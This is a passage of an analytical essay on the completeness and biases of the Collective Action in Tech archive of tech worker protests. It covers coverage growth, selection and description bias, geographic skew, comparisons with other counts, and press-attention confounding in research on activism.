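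An earlier version of the paper, Tan's *Tech Worker Organizing* (2023), used the term "occupational activism" for protests that grew out of a professional identity with a social mission, and contrasted it with labour organising based on an identity as workers. Identity is difficult to code from news reports because they usually cover what people demanded but not how they saw themselves. Demands can be ambiguous too. The Google walkout over sexual misconduct, for example, served a social cause and also protested working conditions.

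## How complete and how biased are the counts?

Collective Action in Tech counted 114 actions worldwide in 2019 and 119 in 2020. Its headline figure for 2021, 69, covers only the United States, so it can't be compared with the earlier totals.

The README allows a fairer comparison because it covers every country. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya list 111 entries dated 2021, which would make the fall about 7 per cent. This is approximate, since CAIT counted 119 at the end of 2020 and volunteers could add late discoveries afterwards. The 111 entries also don't explain the figure of 69, because excluding the roughly two dozen events wholly outside the United States still leaves nearly 90. CAIT may have left out online and multi-country actions, or volunteers may have added American ones after the review.

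CAIT listed twelve unions for 2021 but elsewhere counted fourteen. The list omits unions at the political fundraising platform ActBlue and the online shop provider Big Cartel, which may explain the difference. According to the README, both companies recognised unions in December 2021. One of the twelve listed unions is doubtful. CAIT wrote that workers at HelloFresh had won recognition, but the archive's entry reports that staff at the company's site in Aurora, Colorado, voted against a union by 166 to 91.

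Collective Action in Tech (CAIT) called both 2020 and 2021 record years for unions. Its 2020 list has thirteen organisations, but it covers the whole world and includes works councils. Only five were in the United States, where the number rose to twelve in 2021.

### How a count can grow when protest doesn't

The number of entries depends on how many actions workers take and on what share of them reaches the archive. In this invented example, workers take the same number of actions every year while newspapers become more interested in them:

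| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions workers took | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share that reached the archive | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Entries in the archive | 40 | 60 | 90 |

The count more than doubles even though protest is no more common. Something like this probably happened to the archive around 2019. CAIT set up its repository that March, so volunteers had to search old news for earlier events but could follow later ones as they happened.

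Anway, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor in 2022, used CAIT's figures to report that American tech workers took nearly 70 workplace actions in 2021 and only one in 2012. He added that more than 80 per cent of the decade's actions had occurred since 2019. CAIT also began collecting in 2019, so some of the increase may reflect better coverage of recent years. Some of the growth was almost certainly real, because otherwise workers would have had to take about 70 actions in 2012, of which the archive recorded only one. But these figures can't establish whether protest became ten or fifty times as common.

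Small changes in the count are harder to interpret. CAIT warned that the slow growth in 2020 could mean either that protest had levelled off or that press coverage had peaked. It noted that 47 per cent of *New York Times* stories that year mentioned the pandemic, which may have left less room for coverage of tech workers. If the archive had captured half of all actions in 2019 and 45 per cent in 2020, for example, the true number would have risen by 16 per cent, from 228 to about 264, while the count rose by only 4 per cent.

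The pandemic may also have changed which protests made the news. It was the biggest story of 2020, so news outlets may have been more likely to report a warehouse walkout over infections than an office petition about something else. Three-quarters of the actions CAIT recorded at Amazon that year were directly related to Covid-19. This could explain some of the growth in precarious workers' actions in 2020 and some of the drop in white-collar ones. Home working and the dismissal of outspoken employees may also have contributed to that drop, but the counts can't show how much.

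The increase in protests against racism is more convincing. CAIT recorded none in 2018, two in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Newspapers also paid more attention to racism after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. But even if the archive captured every such protest in 2020, it would have had to miss 17 of 19 in 2019 for the true number to have stayed the same.

### Selection bias and description bias

Researchers who study protest through newspapers face selection bias because some events are more likely than others to get coverage. A large march in a capital city, for example, is more likely to be reported than a small one in a town without a newspaper. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite work by the political scientist Christian Davenport on how a publication's location and politics affect its reporting of social movements, and they believe the same applies to reporting of tech workers' protests.

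CAIT's method adds a further stage of selection, because after an editor decides that an event is worth reporting, CAIT's volunteers still have to find the report. They searched only in English, so they could easily miss a strike that made the front pages in Jakarta or São Paulo.

Description bias concerns how reports describe the events they do cover. On Black Friday in 2020, unions and campaigners protested against Amazon in several countries. The archive's entry begins with thousands of workers walking off the job and ends with a figure of about 40,000. According to a union spokesman, that is how many Amazon employees the participating organisations represented, but a researcher could easily record it as the number of strikers.

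Some entries also rely on articles published before the event. The archive includes a 24-hour strike that drivers for the delivery company Gopuff planned for November 2021 and a national stoppage that Instacart shoppers planned for October 2021. Neither entry gives the turnout or confirms that the strike went ahead. Calling a strike is much easier than organising one, so anyone counting strikes should first check for later reports.

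### The measured skews

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan measured where the actions up to 2020 took place. Boag and colleagues compared the tags for different workers when the archive had about 500 entries.

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the United States, Canada or online | 72% | Nedzhvetskaya and Tan |
| The same, with Europe added | 84% | Nedzhvetskaya and Tan |
| Actions at Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Lyft, Microsoft or Uber | 58% | Nedzhvetskaya and Tan |
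| "White collar" entries for each "blue collar" entry | 1.7 | Boag and colleagues |
| "White collar" entries that also have the "ethics" tag | 49.8% | Boag and colleagues |
| "Blue collar" entries that also have the "ethics" tag | 8.6% | Boag and colleagues |

Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania account for at most 16 per cent of the actions, although they contain most of the world's population and much of its electronics manufacturing. The 72 per cent includes online actions, which people anywhere can join, so it is not strictly a North American share. The ratio of 1.7 doesn't mean that white-collar workers took nearly two-thirds of all actions, because the archive has separate tags for gig, contract and retail workers.

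The last three rows together affect any study of only the "ethics" entries, such as the one by Boag and colleagues. That subset has nearly ten white-collar entries for every blue-collar one. Boag and colleagues acknowledge that their study under-represents warehouse and gig workers.

Some of the skew must reflect real differences between companies. Amazon employs far more people than a small software company, so it would have more protests even if its staff were no more discontented. CAIT recorded more actions at Amazon in 2020 than at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple combined, yet believed it had missed many more by Amazon's warehouse workers, particularly outside the United States. So although Amazon has the most entries, it may also be one of the companies the archive undercounts most.

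The difference in "ethics" tags is probably also partly real. Anway argues that non-office workers have mostly campaigned for better wages, hours and conditions, while office workers, many of whom already have good conditions, have focused on the ethics of their products. His account is plausible, but it isn't independent evidence because he drew on CAIT's report. The difference also depends on how protests are tagged, since a warehouse worker's objection to constant electronic monitoring could be about ethics, working conditions or both.

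Volunteers divided some events more finely than others, which makes the geographic skew worse. The archive has one entry for a July 2020 strike by thousands of delivery workers in more than ten Brazilian state capitals and in cities in Argentina and Mexico. It has two entries for 1 August 2020 about protesters disrupting an Amazon warehouse in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they probably describe the same protest.

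A researcher would need information from outside the press to separate the two kinds of skew. Employment figures would show whether Google has more protests per worker than a smaller company. The National Labor Relations Board's records of election petitions would show how many American union drives the archive missed, except those where the employer recognised the union voluntarily. No comparable record exists for open letters or internal petitions, so the gaps there are much harder to estimate.

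CAIT's remedy, inviting submissions from the public, could do little to correct the geographic skew. Submissions make up about 5 per cent of entries, and even if all of them had come from outside North America and the internet, removing them would only raise the 72 per cent to about 76 per cent. Because CAIT required a published report, submissions are most useful for events that the local press covered in another language.

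### Comparisons with other counts

Abdalla plotted the archive's yearly counts for Google and Microsoft alongside his own, which came from ProQuest's US Newsstream, a database of national newspapers and more than 80 regional and local sources. He counted any purposeful action by a person or group to advance a political or social goal, including 25 lawsuits that might not all pass CAIT's test. Because his definition is broader than CAIT's, the two counts should differ even if both are complete.

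Abdalla found that reported actions at the two companies peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. CAIT also found fewer American actions in 2021 than at their 2019 high. This agreement is weak evidence of a real decline, because both counts depend on the press. Abdalla acknowledges that newspapers may have chosen to report fewer actions, and that he can't correct for this.

Matching individual events would reveal more than comparing totals. Suppose one list has 60 actions, the other has 50, and 30 appear in both. The first list then contains 30 of the second list's 50, or 60 per cent. If it contains the same share of all actions, the true total is about 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make an event more likely to appear in the other, which is clearly false for two lists based on news. Both will include famous walkouts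 and miss obscure ones, so the true total would probably be higher than 100, but the estimate would still be useful as a rough minimum.

Anonymous and Chau offer evidence about how much attention actions received rather than how completely the archive covers them. The 1,391 Hacker News posts that they matched to the archive had 58,984 comments. The ten most discussed actions received 47 per cent of the comments, and all ten took place in the United States. The most discussed action outside the United States, a protest over unpaid wages at an Indian iPhone factory, ranked twenty-third. Actions that didn't involve blue-collar, contract or gig workers received 4.5 times as many comments as those that did.

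These figures can't show which events the archive lacks, because Anonymous and Chau started from events already in it. They show what one audience of technology professionals finds interesting. If editors at technology publications have similar readers in mind, they may favour the same events, which would produce skews like those in the archive. Anonymous and Chau searched for discussions using the news links in each entry, so they may have found more comments for actions with more links.

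Cornell University's Labor Action Tracker covers strikes, lockouts and labour protests across all American industries, while CAIT covers many more kinds of action in one industry worldwide. An open letter from a thousand engineers would count as one action in CAIT's archive but would not appear in a count of strikes. To make a useful comparison, a researcher would first have to select only the American strikes from CAIT's archive and remove those that workers planned but may not have held.

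Boag and colleagues warn that the archive is missing many actions and that the information about the rest is uneven, so it is risky to conclude from the archive that something never happened. For example, they write that it contains no example of a majority strike. But according to the archive's entry on the August 2021 walkout by tech workers at the *New York Times*, 300 people, more than half of the bargaining unit, stopped work. Whether that was a majority strike depends on the definition of a strike.

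They also warn that the archive does not show whole campaigns. The campaign for a union at Amazon's main Staten Island warehouse has at least five entries between October 2021 and April 2022, for two petitions, a walkout, a ruling on signatures and the final vote. A union that won quick recognition from its employer might have only one. The number of entries depends on how long the process took and how closely reporters followed it, so it does not show which union had more support.

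### Does social activism lead to labour activism?

These flaws matter most when researchers use reported actions to explain why other actions happened. Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that taking part in social activism made labour activism more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They argue that protesting together creates solidarity among professionals and brings them into conflict with management, which leads them to organise over their own working conditions.

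Their data set may not share all of the archive's flaws, but any data set built from public reports would have similar ones. If reports missed actions at random, the study would probably understate the link, because some companies where employees had protested would be counted as having no protest, making the two groups look more alike.

Press attention is a more serious concern because it varies between companies. Imagine 200 companies, each with a 50 per cent chance of social activism in one year and a 50 per cent chance of labour activism in the next. Neither has any effect on the other. Half of the companies are famous, and reporters cover 80 per cent of the actions there. The other half are obscure, and reporters cover only 20 per cent. On average, a researcher relying on news would find this:

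| First year | Companies | Companies with reported labour activism the next year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported social activism | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| No reported social activism | 150 | 33 | 22% |

Social activism has no effect on labour activism, but appears to make it about 50% more likely. This is because 40 of the 50 companies in the first row are famous, and reporters would have noticed labour activism at those companies anyway.

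A regression can remove this problem by comparing each company with itself at different times, because constant fame affects every period equally. Changes in press attention are harder to correct for. After 20,000 Google employees walked out in November 2018, reporters had a good reason to find sources among the staff. Those sources could later have told them about a pay dispute that would once have stayed inside the company. Such extra reporting would produce the pattern that Tan and colleagues found, possibly with a similar delay.

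Researchers could test this explanation by controlling for how many articles newspapers published about each company's staff, or by measuring labour activism with petitions to the National Labor Relations Board, which exist whether or not a reporter notices them. They could also check whether labour activism predicts later social activism. If press attention were the whole explanation, each should predict the other about equally well, because reporters who came for a union drive would also hear about an ethics petition.

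Individual cases suggest that the link is at least partly real. Employees at Google's Zurich office first contacted the union Syndicom because management had not addressed their concerns about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. In July 2020 they voted to have Syndicom represent them. Press attention might explain why the archive has an entry for the vote, but not why the employees turned to a union. The organisers of the Alphabet Workers Union likewise said that a decade of collective actions at Google had laid its foundation. At Catalist, a political data company, 30 of the 38 employees had joined a union by June 2021. According to the archive's entry, they believed in the general benefits of organising and, unlike the Google employees in Zurich, were not responding to any particular mistreatment.
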